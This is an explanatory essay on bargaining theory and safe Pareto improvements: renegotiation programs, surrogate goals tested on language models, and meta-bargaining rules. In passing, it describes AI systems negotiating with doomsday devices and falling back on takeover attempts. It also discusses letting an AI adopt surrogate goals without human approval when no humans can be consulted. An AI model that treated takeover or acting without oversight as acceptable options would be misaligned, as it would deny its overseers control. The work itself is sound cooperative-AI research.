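Ada and Ben could do the same with delegates. Suppose each delegate insists on its owner's favourite protocol 70% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium described earlier. The delegates then fail to agree 58% of the time, and each owner's average payoff is 3.1. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that failure will lead to a return to the status quo instead of mutual defection, but tell the delegates to bargain as if the payoffs from failure were still (1, 1). The delegates fail as often as before, but Ada's average rises to 4.84 and Ben's to 3.68. Both would gain at any failure rate above zero.

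This reasoning assumes that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. It also assumes that delegates never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to an outsider who must choose which of two games other people will play, without knowing which equilibrium they would reach in either.

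### How a renegotiation program works

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries coordinate their instructions. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé asked whether agents that choose their programs separately, each acting on its own beliefs, would also adopt safe Pareto improvements. Their basic tool is the renegotiation program, which has two parts. The default program is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted. The renegotiation function lists a replacement for each outcome that the owner wants to improve, and no replacement may leave either agent worse off. The program runs as follows:

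1. Read the other program. If it is not a renegotiation program, do what the default program would do against it.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. Look up the replacement for that outcome in both renegotiation functions.
4. If the replacements match, play the owner's part in the replacement.
5. If they differ, play the owner's part in the original outcome.

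DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate this with their Scheduling Game, the example from the first section, in which two assistants must name the same time slot. The payoffs are (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2, (1, 1) for slot 3, and (0, 0) for no meeting. Suppose both default programs always name their owner's favourite slot. Each renegotiation program recognises the other and computes that the defaults would name slots 1 and 2, so the assistants would not meet. If both functions replace this outcome with slot 3, both programs name slot 3 and each owner gets 1. If one function replaces it with slot 3 and the other with slot 1, the programs still name slots 1 and 2, and both owners get 0.

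The replacement can still be a conflict if it is less destructive. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but when the demands clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices.

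DiGiovanni and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that adding the same renegotiation function to both programs is a safe Pareto improvement. The result is either the outcome of the original programs or a replacement at least as good for both owners.

Proposition 2 is about an owner who decides alone whether to add a renegotiation function to her program. If Ada adds one and Ben's program doesn't renegotiate, or renegotiates but lists a different replacement, her program acts as it would have without the function. If the replacements match, she does at least as well as before. So whatever program she had in mind, she never expects to lose by adding the function.

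This argument assumes that Ben's program doesn't punish Ada's for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs don't end up renegotiating, his must treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default program. Some simple programs violate this assumption. For example, a copy-matching program would defect against a copy of itself to which Ada had added a renegotiation function.

### Accepting more than one replacement

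If Ada's function replaces mutual defection with X and Ben's replaces it with Y, they still haven't agreed on an outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the "SPI selection problem", where SPI stands for safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program lists a set of acceptable replacements instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in it is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Otherwise, the original outcome stands.

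Suppose Ada accepts any improvement on (1, 1) that gives Ben no more than 4, which includes X. Ben accepts any improvement that gives Ada no more than 4, which includes Y. The best outcome they both accept is (4, 4). They can produce it on average with a lottery that picks Y one time in three and otherwise keeps the status quo. If Ben had also accepted X, they would have adopted it, because it gives Ada 8 and Ben the same 4. Ada can therefore avoid the worst result and still have a chance of the best one.

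Both programs need to use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither agent has much reason to prefer a particular one, because an agent can make up for an unfavourable function by changing its set. If the function tends to favour Ben, Ada can leave out the outcomes she likes less. The agents still have to settle on one function, just as they have to settle on a programming language.

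An agent can still do worse by using a fixed set. Suppose Ada's set contains only (7, 3.5), the average result of picking X three times in four and otherwise keeping the status quo. If Ben's set contains only (4, 4), she gains by adding (4, 4) to hers. But if his set contains both outcomes, adding (4, 4) may reduce her payoff from 7 to 4, because neither outcome is better for both agents and the selection function might pick (4, 4). DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program choose its set after reading how the other program chooses. Ada's program can then include (4, 4) only when Ben's set contains (4, 4) alone.

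### The Pareto meet minimum

In the running example, the Pareto meet minimum is (4, 4). It gives each agent the lowest payoff that agent could get anywhere on the Pareto frontier. Ada's lowest is 4, at Y, and Ben's is 4, at X. In the Scheduling Game, the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1).

DiGiovanni and colleagues' Theorem 3 describes how agents could guarantee themselves these payoffs. Ada's program first works out the result it would otherwise reach, including any renegotiation. It then adds improvements on that result to its set. These improvements raise Ben's payoff to 4 if it would have been lower, and otherwise leave it unchanged. They give Ada at least 4, and no less than she would have had. Starting from (1, 1), her program adds every outcome from (4, 4) to (8, 4). Ben's program adds every outcome from (4, 4) to (4, 8), so the two sets share (4, 4).

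The theorem applies when each agent's program is optimal given that agent's beliefs, but the programs together leave at least one agent below the Pareto meet minimum. Extending both programs then keeps each one optimal given the same beliefs and guarantees both agents at least that minimum. An agent may expect to do equally well without the extension, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents add acceptable outcomes whenever they expect to do no worse by adding them.

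The theorem has two other important conditions. If new outcomes in the overlap improve on the old result for both agents, the selection function must not pick something worse for either. Ben's program must also not punish Ada's for the extension. It may add some of the same outcomes to its own set, but must otherwise leave that set unchanged.

Macé and colleagues note that Matthew Rabin had already shown in the 1990s that bargainers get at least these payoffs in equilibrium, where they know each other's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues' agents, by contrast, can have mistaken beliefs. How much the guarantee helps depends on the fallback. If the fallback is mutual defection, the guarantee raises both agents' payoffs from 1 to 4, but if it is the status quo, the guarantee raises only Ben's, from 2 to 4.

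Ada has a reason not to offer Ben more than the 4 he would get from X. Suppose his program would have accepted X, and she adds (7, 5) to her set. Ben can now refuse X, hold out for (7, 5) and gain 1 at her expense. If she never offers him more than 4, he can't gain this way by refusing X. Yudkowsky's sliding scale of unfair but acceptable outcomes follows a similar principle.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help, even if every round has to improve both payoffs. Suppose Ada believes that if she improves her offers a little each round, Ben will raise his until he offers her almost 8 in the last round. Her best plan is to raise her offers very slowly, perhaps from 4 to 4.1 over all the rounds. If Ben believes the same about her, they finish at about (4.1, 4.1). DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds, some beliefs leave the agents as close to the Pareto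 meet minimum as one likes. Agents with other beliefs could do much better.

### The Costly War game

Macé and colleagues explain the argument with a simpler game that involves no programs. The nations of Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, but if they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50. Neither knows what the other will demand.

Each nation independently makes two commitments. It proposes a replacement for the disagreement point, which takes effect only if the other nation proposes the same one. It also chooses a bargaining strategy, which it will use whether or not the replacement takes effect. The least either nation can get from an efficient division is nothing, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). The nations might reach this outcome by both leaving the territory alone.

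If both propose (0, 0) and the talks succeed, the proposal changes nothing. If the talks fail, each nation avoids a loss of 50. Neither can lose by making the proposal, as long as the bargaining strategies stay the same.

Replacing (0, 0) with an even split would be better for both sides, but Aliceland may not want to propose it. If Aliceland thinks Bobbesia will almost certainly propose giving Aliceland the whole territory, it should propose that too. Bobbesia might make such a generous proposal if it expects its tough demands to usually succeed, and expects that whenever they fail, Aliceland will have insisted on everything.

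### Finnveden's objection

Theorem 3 follows from its assumptions, but the researcher Lukas Finnveden found a problem with the assumption that Ben's program won't punish Ada's for the extension. Her program offers (4, 4) to any program that renegotiates by the same method, however little that program would accept. Ben therefore has less to lose by holding out against a program that makes this offer.

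Suppose Ben's program can accept the even lottery, which he is sure Ada's will also accept, or hold out for Y. If a clash leads to (1, 1), holding out is better for him only if he thinks her program is more than 71% likely to accept Y. If a clash leads to (4, 4), the threshold falls to 50%. If he thinks the probability is 60%, his best program accepts the lottery when Ada makes no offer to replace (1, 1) with (4, 4), and holds out for Y when she does. Making the offer would therefore reduce Ada's payoff from 6 to 4, whether or not her program accepted Y.

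In a comment on the post by Macé and colleagues, one of them agreed that the original argument was "pretty questionable" and suggested that Ada's program add the extra outcomes only if Ben's program did not respond to this offer by becoming less accommodating. If Ben's program held out because of the offer, it would then get 1 instead of 4. The commenter thought this repair was promising but was not very confident that it worked.

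The repair was still unfinished in April 2026, when DiGiovanni wrote in the research agenda that the algorithm "should be reworked" and that making the offer conditional seemed straightforward but needed a formal check. The post's summary originally described the required assumptions about beliefs as "mild", but a July 2026 revision changed this to "arguably strong". Until somebody proves a corrected theorem, the guarantee of (4, 4) depends on a belief that agents may have good reason to reject.

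### Whether a better fallback raises demands

The repair would stop Ben's program from reacting to Ada's offer, but Ben himself can react earlier, when he chooses which program to submit. In the earlier game, each agent either insists on its favourite protocol or gives way. With (4, 4) in place of (1, 1), an agent that insists gets 8 if the other gives way and 4 if not. An agent that gives way gets 4 in both cases. Giving way is therefore never better than insisting, and it is worse if there is any chance that the other agent will give way.

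If both agents respond by always insisting, they always fail to agree and get 4 each. The table compares this with what they would get if they insisted as often as before. It covers both versions of the game, one where two agents who give way get the fallback and one where they hold an even lottery between X and Y.

| If both give way | Average payoff with (1, 1) as the fallback | With (4, 4), demands unchanged | With (4, 4), both always insist |
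|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 3.1 | 4.84 | 4 |
| Even lottery | 5.2 | 5.68 | 4 |

In the first version, the softer fallback leaves the agents better off, even after they raise their demands. In the second, it leaves them worse off, because fear of mutual defection had been leading them to compromise.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' propositions correspond to the third column. The researchers compare each program with the same program plus renegotiation, holding the agents' beliefs fixed. This is the right comparison for an agent that has already settled on its demands, but we can't infer from it which default programs agents would choose if they all expected renegotiation to protect them.

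In the essay *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni explains why renegotiation doesn't invite higher demands, whereas simply conceding after a clash does. A renegotiation program changes its behaviour only if the other program demands no more from it than from its default program. If an opponent raises its demand in response to the renegotiation function, the program therefore keeps its default behaviour. The new behaviour also need not involve a lower demand.

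This is a good answer to the worry about programs that take advantage of renegotiators, but it does not cover the case where Ben expects to fall back on (4, 4) and so submits a program that insists on Y against everybody. His program treats Ada's program the same with or without the renegotiation function, so it still qualifies for the replacement.

The research agenda takes up this problem, which DiGiovanni compares to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It describes two conditions that agents might impose on each other before agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement:

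- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other agent had not taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other agent would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition but fail the second. For example, it might demand 60% from everybody, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other side would refuse to renegotiate. The same is true of Ben if he always insists on Y but would have accepted the lottery without the prospect of (4, 4). If Ada's program then doesn't renegotiate, Ben's demand for Y leaves them both with 1.

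According to DiGiovanni, participation independence is enough when agents commit simultaneously and the assumptions about beliefs hold. The agenda leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. One reason to want it is that agents that always insist can satisfy participation independence and still lose most of the benefit (last column of the table). However, the stronger condition would be hard to check. Ada can read how Ben's program responds to other programs, but she can't tell from its text what he would have submitted if he had never heard of renegotiation.

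An agent might also base its demands only on whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, because it fears that a more detailed response would make it exploitable. DiGiovanni credits this objection to Finnveden and James Faville. If agents do this, one that refuses to renegotiate could demand more from those that are willing to. Making Ada's offer conditional would not protect her from this, because such an agent isn't interested in the offer.

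### Improving every outcome in proportion

Improving only the failed outcome makes insisting more attractive relative to giving way. Nathaniel Sauerberg and Caspar Oesterheld avoid this by improving the other outcomes too, so the incentives stay the same.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied promises that anyone who watched the game can verify afterwards, without reading code or a delegate's instructions. In the simplest case, the players promise not to take certain actions. They can also promise to carry out a particular result for each combination of announcements in a "token game", where they announce actions that mean nothing in themselves. If players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default, they can also promise to act on that information. For some of these promises, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally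 hard.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments between the players. One of their examples is a game of Chicken in which the second driver has a third option, conceding, that pays (8, 0). Conceding is always worse for the second driver than swerving, so normally it would never happen. The token game uses it to improve the other outcomes:

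| What the players announce | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Only the first dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Only the second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. To produce (5, 3), for example, the second driver concedes and the first pays 3. To produce (−2, −2), the drivers hold a lottery in which both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

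A crash is now much less harmful, but drivers have no more reason to dare. Compared with swerving, daring now gains a driver 1 instead of 2 if the other swerves, and loses 5 instead of 10 if the other dares. Both amounts have halved, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver still dares one time in six, and they still crash one time in 36.

Ada and Ben can't use this solution. X and Y already have the highest possible total, so changing either outcome to give one agent more would give the other less. A proportional rule that leaves payoffs of 8 and 4 unchanged also leaves a payoff of 1 unchanged. Neither payments between Ada and Ben nor promises to destroy some of their own payoffs change this, though such promises help in certain other games.

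In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, the players could still gain by selling an outsider a security that pays out when they announce a bad outcome. Suppose Ada and Ben can pay each other, and promise always to carry out a protocol worth 12 in total. If their announcements clash, they pay the security's holder 10 and divide the rest so that each has 1, the same as after a real clash. If their announcements clash 58% of the time, the security is worth 5.8 on average. Selling it at that price gives them 2.9 each and raises each one's average from 3.1 to 6.

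The players receive the same payment whatever they announce, so it gives neither of them a new reason to insist. But they must not commit to a strategy before the sale, because they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence over their choices. The players also must not learn the price before they announce, since it might change what they believe about each other. If no outsider will buy the security, two pairs of players in separate games could swap theirs.

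To see how often improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Letting players destroy payoffs, and especially letting them make payments, led to more and larger improvements than plain token games. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they let one player gain at the other's expense.

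### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent to redirect threats towards something the owner doesn't care about. One example of a threat is Ben's threat of sabotage, which moved the agreement from (6, 6) to (4.5, 7.5). If Ben carried it out, Ada would lose 4 and he would lose 1.

Suppose Ada gives her agent the goal of preventing Ben from throwing away 1 of his own payoff, and the agent cares about this as much as about the sabotage. Ben can now threaten to throw away 1 instead. Her agent makes the same concessions, so they still agree on (4.5, 7.5). But if the talks fail, they get (1, 0) instead of (−3, 0), which leaves Ada better off by 4 and Ben no worse off. The surrogate goal does not protect Ada from extortion, since the threat still makes her concede 1.5.

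*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compares surrogate goals with two other ways of dealing with threats. Unlike a commitment to refuse all threats, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side. Unlike offering a fixed payment to be left alone, it doesn't require the owner to judge how strong the other side's position is. But Ben has to believe that Ada's agent really cares about the surrogate goal. Even then, he has no reason to prefer the harmless surrogate threat if both threats are equally easy to carry out and work equally well. To give him a reason, Ada could make her agent slightly less likely to give in to real threats or, as the research agenda suggests, choose a surrogate threat that is slightly easier for Ben to carry out.

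Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In a typical case, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about the owner's business unless the owner leaves a market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn the $100. The model should be as likely to give in to one as to the other. The researchers compared four methods:

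- A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer surrogate threats with the responses it gave to the corresponding real ones.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into a real one, and then asks for a response to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step procedure uses a model specially trained to translate.

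The three steps take place in separate conversations. A single conversation would show the model that the threat was harmless to the owner, which might make it less likely to give in. When it receives only the translated threat, it has to respond as it would to a real one, provided the first two steps worked.

Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The researchers also checked for side effects, such as models that tried to stop money from being burned when nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure did best on these tests because it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat. Prompting and fine-tuning had strong unwanted effects on some tests and models.

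All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now old, so the comparison between methods may not hold for current models. The experiments also tested only the agent that receives the threat, which chose whether to give in, but surrogate goals reduce harm only if the agents that make threats notice them, trust them and change what they threaten.

DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If Ada's agent adopts the goal first, it sets its demands while caring about the threats it will face. If she fixes the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later make failure harmless to her, she has a reason to set them too high. Foreknowledge independence is meant to prevent the same problem.

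The agenda also warns that early decisions could make safe Pareto improvements impossible later. For example, developers might try to guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments of this kind without considering safer alternatives.

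## Whether the fallback itself has to be agreed

Renegotiation programs, and default schemes that Ada and Ben set up themselves, work only if both agents first accept the same terms for the fallback. The two agents have reasons to disagree about those terms, as well as about the protocol.

### The regress

Under the Nash solution, Ada does better if the fallback is the status quo, which leads to (7, 5), and Ben does better if it is mutual defection, which leads to (6, 6). If they negotiate over which fallback to adopt, those talks can also fail. If both would then defect, Ben can refuse any fallback that would give him less than 6. Ada would therefore like to agree beforehand to return to the status quo if the talks fail, but Ben would refuse that for the same reason.

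The argument has four steps:

1. The fallback affects how the agents share the gains, so they prefer different fallbacks.
2. If they have to choose the fallback by agreement, they must negotiate over it.
3. That negotiation needs a fallback of its own, which affects what they choose.
4. They therefore prefer different fallbacks for the second negotiation as well, and so on without end.

Something will happen when talks fail, whether or not anybody agreed to it, so the chain of fallbacks has to end. The argument proves only that Ada and Ben cannot have agreed on every fallback in the chain. The last one must come from another source, such as habit, an outside authority or each agent's own decision.

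The agents share an interest in changing to a milder fallback only because they might fail to adopt a protocol. Suppose they fail one time in five, whatever the fallback is, and otherwise reach the Nash solution.

| Fallback | Agreement if the talks succeed | Ada's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection (1, 1) | (6, 6) | 5 | 5 |
| Status quo (4, 2) | (7, 5) | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Plain protocol (5, 5) | (6, 6) | 5.8 | 5.8 |
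| Plain protocol tilted towards Ada (5.5, 4.5) | (6.5, 5.5) | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Plain protocol tilted towards Ben (4.5, 5.5) | (5.5, 6.5) | 5.3 | 6.3 |

If the alternative is mutual defection, Ada and Ben both gain from any of the three plain protocols. But each wants the one that favours them over the other, so they have a second bargaining problem with the same structure as the first.

The closer a fallback is to the Pareto frontier, the more agreeing on it resembles agreeing on the protocol itself. No agent will accept an agreement that gives it less than the fallback does, so a fallback near the frontier leaves few agreements possible.

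| Fallback | Surplus | Ada's payoff from the agreements still open |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 | 4 to 8 |
| (5, 5) | 2 | 5 to 7 |
| (5.9, 5.9) | 0.2 | 5.9 to 6.1 |
| (7.4, 4.4) | 0.2 | 7.4 to 7.6 |

If the fallback is mutual defection, the agents can still negotiate for X, Y or any lottery between them. A fallback of (5.9, 5.9) or (7.4, 4.4) leaves almost nothing to negotiate, so choosing between these two is effectively a choice between an even lottery and one that strongly favours X. Agreeing on a fallback that makes failure nearly harmless is therefore about as hard as agreeing on a protocol.

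### Fallbacks that nobody has to agree on

The regress never starts if each agent decides for itself what to do after a failure. In DiGiovanni's model, each program reports its own policy for that case, and in Nash's theory each player chooses its own threat. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) cites a 1978 paper by Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal in which the players choose the disagreement point this way and an arbitrator then applies a fixed rule. If the rule is well behaved, the game has only one equilibrium outcome.

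This answer works well for fallbacks made up of separate actions, such as defection or sabotage. It doesn't cover fallbacks that both agents have to carry out together, such as a lottery, a plain protocol or a rule for taking turns, because the agents would still have to agree on which one to use. Separate choices can also leave both agents badly off. If Ada raids while Ben sabotages, they get (−4, −3), but both could have done better by planning their fallback together.

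Kalai and Rosenthal's players, like Nash's, also know in advance how the arbitrator will divide the gains. They use that rule to work out which fallback action is worth choosing. Agents who have not agreed on a rule can each pick an action and still disagree about what the resulting fallback entitles them to.

Sometimes the agents can't tell what their separate choices would produce. Vartiainen's example is two roommates in the only apartment available in town, who have to agree on who cleans, who cooks and when friends can visit. If they don't agree, they still have to live together, and will settle into some pattern that neither wants to change alone. Suppose that in one such pattern the first roommate does all the cleaning and the payoffs are (2, 6), while in another the second does and they are (6, 2). If a good set of rules is worth 12 in total, splitting the surplus evenly gives (4,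 8) in the first case and (8, 4) in the second. Both roommates know they would end up in one of these patterns if they failed to agree, but because they don't know which, they can't use the Nash solution to divide the gains.

### Choosing the agreement and the reference point together

Vartiainen proposes deriving the missing disagreement point from the set of possible outcomes. Bargaining theorists justify their solutions with axioms, which are conditions any acceptable solution should meet. Vartiainen cites a proof by John Conley and colleagues that no rule can meet the standard axioms without some reference point, because the axioms require a common starting point for measuring each party's gains. Many formulas could supply a reference point, and each leads to a different solution. Vartiainen also complains that writers on arbitration typically choose a disagreement point without explaining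 why anyone would carry it out.

His "extended solution" selects a pair of outcomes, a solution s and a reference outcome r. Nash takes r as given and looks for the s that maximises the product of the gains. Vartiainen lets both vary, and maximises

(s1 − r1) × (s2 − r2)

over every pair of possible outcomes in which s is at least as good as r for both parties. He proved that this is the only method that satisfies suitably extended versions of Nash's four conditions: efficiency, equal treatment of parties in equal positions, and indifference to both rescaled payoffs and irrelevant options.

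Suppose the possible outcomes for Ada and Ben are X, Y, the status quo, mutual defection and the lotteries among them. With the status quo as the reference outcome, the best agreement is (7, 5), and the product of their gains is 3 × 3 = 9. With mutual defection as the reference outcome, the best agreement is (6, 6), and the product is 5 × 5 = 25. No other pair of reference outcome and agreement gives a larger product, so the method selects (6, 6) as the solution and (1, 1) as the reference outcome. The method doesn't depend on what would happen without an agreement, so Ada cannot object that they would return to the status quo.

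In this example, the product is largest when the reference outcome has the lowest total payoff, as long as neither agent's share reaches the limit of 8. Adding a destructive option to the set can therefore change the result. If the set includes Ben's sabotage, which pays (−3, 0), the product rises to 7.5 × 7.5 = 56.25 and the solution becomes (4.5, 7.5), as in Nash's threat game. Even an act that nobody would threaten can do this. If Ada could wreck her own workshop, for payoffs of (−5, 1), the largest product with that as the reference outcome would be 9 × 7 = 63, at Y. Having that option would leave her with 2 less than she gets at (6, 6).

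In the roommates example, Vartiainen counts only rules that the roommates would follow without outside enforcement. A similar restriction would exclude sabotage, since Ben would rather defect, and it would stop Ada from wrecking her own workshop. But Ada and Ben may need binding programs to sustain X and Y. In that case, they would have to allow outcomes that require enforcement as agreements but not as reference outcomes, whereas Vartiainen uses a single set for both. Ben's share varies between 6 and 7.5 depending on what is in the set, so the two agents also have a reason to argue about what to include.

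The method can also fail to select a single division. Vartiainen notes that it gives a single pair whenever the boundary of the set has no straight stretches, and that a small change in the set can make the result jump. Suppose Ben can impose (−3, 0), Ada can impose (0, −3), and they cannot both attack at once. These two outcomes and all lotteries between them total −3, so the method allows every agreement from (4.5, 7.5) to (7.5, 4.5). If Ada's attack became slightly more destructive to Ben, that attack would be the only possible reference outcome and she would get about 7.5.

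### Who accepts the axioms

A proof from axioms persuades only those who accept them. Vartiainen showed what else becomes possible if any one of his is dropped:

- **Without efficiency,** the two outcomes can change places, so the bad one becomes the solution and the good one the reference outcome.
- **Without equal treatment,** one party's gain can count for more. If Ada's gain has a weight of 0.6 and Ben's 0.4, she gets 7 instead of 6 when the reference outcome is (1, 1).
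- **Without indifference to rescaling,** the method can maximise the total gain, which does not settle how Ada and Ben should divide the 12.
- **Without indifference to irrelevant options,** an extended Kalai-Smorodinsky solution becomes available. It draws a line from the point where both parties get their worst possible payoffs to the point where both get their best, and takes the highest and lowest possible outcomes on that line.

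If the set contains Ben's sabotage, the line in the last rule runs from (−3, 0) to (8, 8), and Ada and Ben agree on about (5.7, 6.3) instead of (4.5, 7.5). Ben therefore has a reason to insist that irrelevant options should not matter, and Ada has a reason to deny it. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* noted that, ideally, one would identify unwanted axioms before having a motive to look for one to cut.

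*Bargaining with endogenous disagreement* (Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters, 2012) extends the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution within Vartiainen's framework. The extension selects a single pair of outcomes in a large class of problems, and axioms justify it on parts of that class. In the working paper's abstract, the disagreement outcome is what results if the parties do not accept the compromise. The published abstract says only that it "may serve as a reference point" and mentions other interpretations. The difference matters for Ada and Ben because a reference point can help an arbitrator explain a division, but it won't deter either of them from refusing unless someone will carry out the disagreement outcome.

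Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, stay closer to Nash. They argue that a rational party accepts no less than it could get by acting alone, and no less than the worst it would get from any efficient agreement. Their reference point gives each party the higher of these two amounts, and they modify two of Nash's axioms to fit it. Ada and Ben each get at least 4 from every efficient agreement, so the reference point is (4, 4), the Pareto meet minimum, and the agreement is (6, 6), whether the fallback is (4, 2), (1, 1) or (−3, 0).

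Ben would then gain nothing from sabotage, but Ada would also lose the advantage the status quo gives her. If failure really leads to (4, 2), she still has less to lose than Ben and can hold out for 7. The new reference point also changes little when the parties can divide a sum however they like, because the worst efficient agreement then leaves a party with nothing, so only the payoff from acting alone matters.

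Another approach uses a procedure instead of appealing to axioms. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), two players take turns proposing sets of alternatives from which the other must choose. The procedure leads self-interested players to an efficient compromise based on a common scale for their preferences. But it requires players to choose from what they are offered, and a fallback is needed because players are free to reject everything. Somebody therefore still has to get Ada and Ben to take part in the procedure.

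### Bargaining over bargaining rules

If Ada and Ben cannot agree on a rule, they could each name one and use a further game to settle the disagreement. Economists call this "meta-bargaining". In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986), each player chooses a bargaining solution, the rule that determines how much that player demands. If the demands cannot both be met, the game removes every agreement that would give a player more than it demanded, then applies both rules again to the agreements that remain.

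Suppose the fallback is (4, 2). Ada names the Nash solution and Ben names Kalai-Smorodinsky, which gives him 5.6 instead of 5.

| Round | Ada's demand under Nash | Ben's demand under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.27 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.13 |
| 4 | 7 | 5.06 |

The Nash solution does not change when the game removes options it would not have selected, so Ada repeats her demand. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each side could get. The first round lowers Ben's maximum from 8 to 5.6 but Ada's only from 8 to 7, and each later round lowers his again. His demand therefore falls towards 5, and they end up at (7, 5). Van Damme proved that naming the Nash solution is the only choice that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

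Players in this game can name only rules that are efficient, unaffected by rescaling and symmetric. The rules must also respond to attitudes to risk in a particular way, which in bargaining theory usually means that a player never suffers when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. A rule that gives Ada everything is therefore not allowed, and the players have already agreed on a lot before they start. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes these restrictions. Its game allows any bargaining solution and any number of players, and it also supports the Nash solution.

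Elisabeth Naeve-Steinweg's *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (1999) shows that the result of van Damme's game can also be inefficient. Suppose Ada names Kalai-Smorodinsky and asks for 6.4, while Ben names Nash and asks for 5. The demands are compatible, but they total only 11.4, and the game has already removed every better outcome. Naeve-Steinweg designed a version that avoids this inefficiency and reaches the same conclusions.

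A more serious difficulty is that other games of this kind select other rules. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) describes how Youngsub Chun altered van Damme's game so that only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is optimal. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* alters Chun's game so that only the equal-gains rule is optimal. In the game in Naeve-Steinweg's *The Averaging Mechanism* (1997), each player does best, whatever the other does, by choosing the rule that gives that player everything. The game proceeds in steps, and its result is the discrete Raiffa solution. The table shows what each selected rule gives Ada and Ben when the fallback is (4, 2).

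| Game over rules | Rule it supports | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme | Nash | 7 | 5 |
| Chun | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Chun's game, altered again | Equal gains | 7 | 5 |
| Averaging | Discrete Raiffa | 6 | 6 |

The last row assumes that the rule most favourable to each agent selects that agent's favourite protocol, so averaging the two rules gives the even lottery between X and Y.

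Ada would choose van Damme's game and Ben would choose averaging. Each has one point at stake, as they did when they disagreed about whether to fall back on the status quo or on mutual defection. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, add another game, called Unanimous-Concession, and compare it with the others partly by the axioms each satisfies. A theorist can sensibly choose a game this way, but Ada and Ben would again have to settle whose axioms to use.

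### Raising the fallback step by step

An infinite series of negotiations would not be a problem if each one left much less to argue about than the one before, as in Raiffa's procedure. At each step, the parties replace their current fallback with a coin toss between their favourite remaining agreements, then look for agreements better for both than the toss.

Suppose two parties can reach any pair of payoffs up to the curve x² + y² = 1, and get (0, 0) if they fail to agree. The first party's favourite agreement is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1), so a coin toss gives each an average of 0.5. With 0.5 guaranteed to the other, the most that either can now get is √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.866. A toss between (0.866, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.866) gives each 0.683. In general, a fallback of d for each party leads to a new fallback of

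(d + √(1 − d²)) / 2.

| Tosses so far | Fallback payoff for each | Most that either could still get | Distance from the final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.730 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.0004 |

The payoffs approach 1/√2, about 0.7071, where the even split meets the curve. After three steps, the parties would lose almost nothing by stopping and carrying out the latest coin toss.

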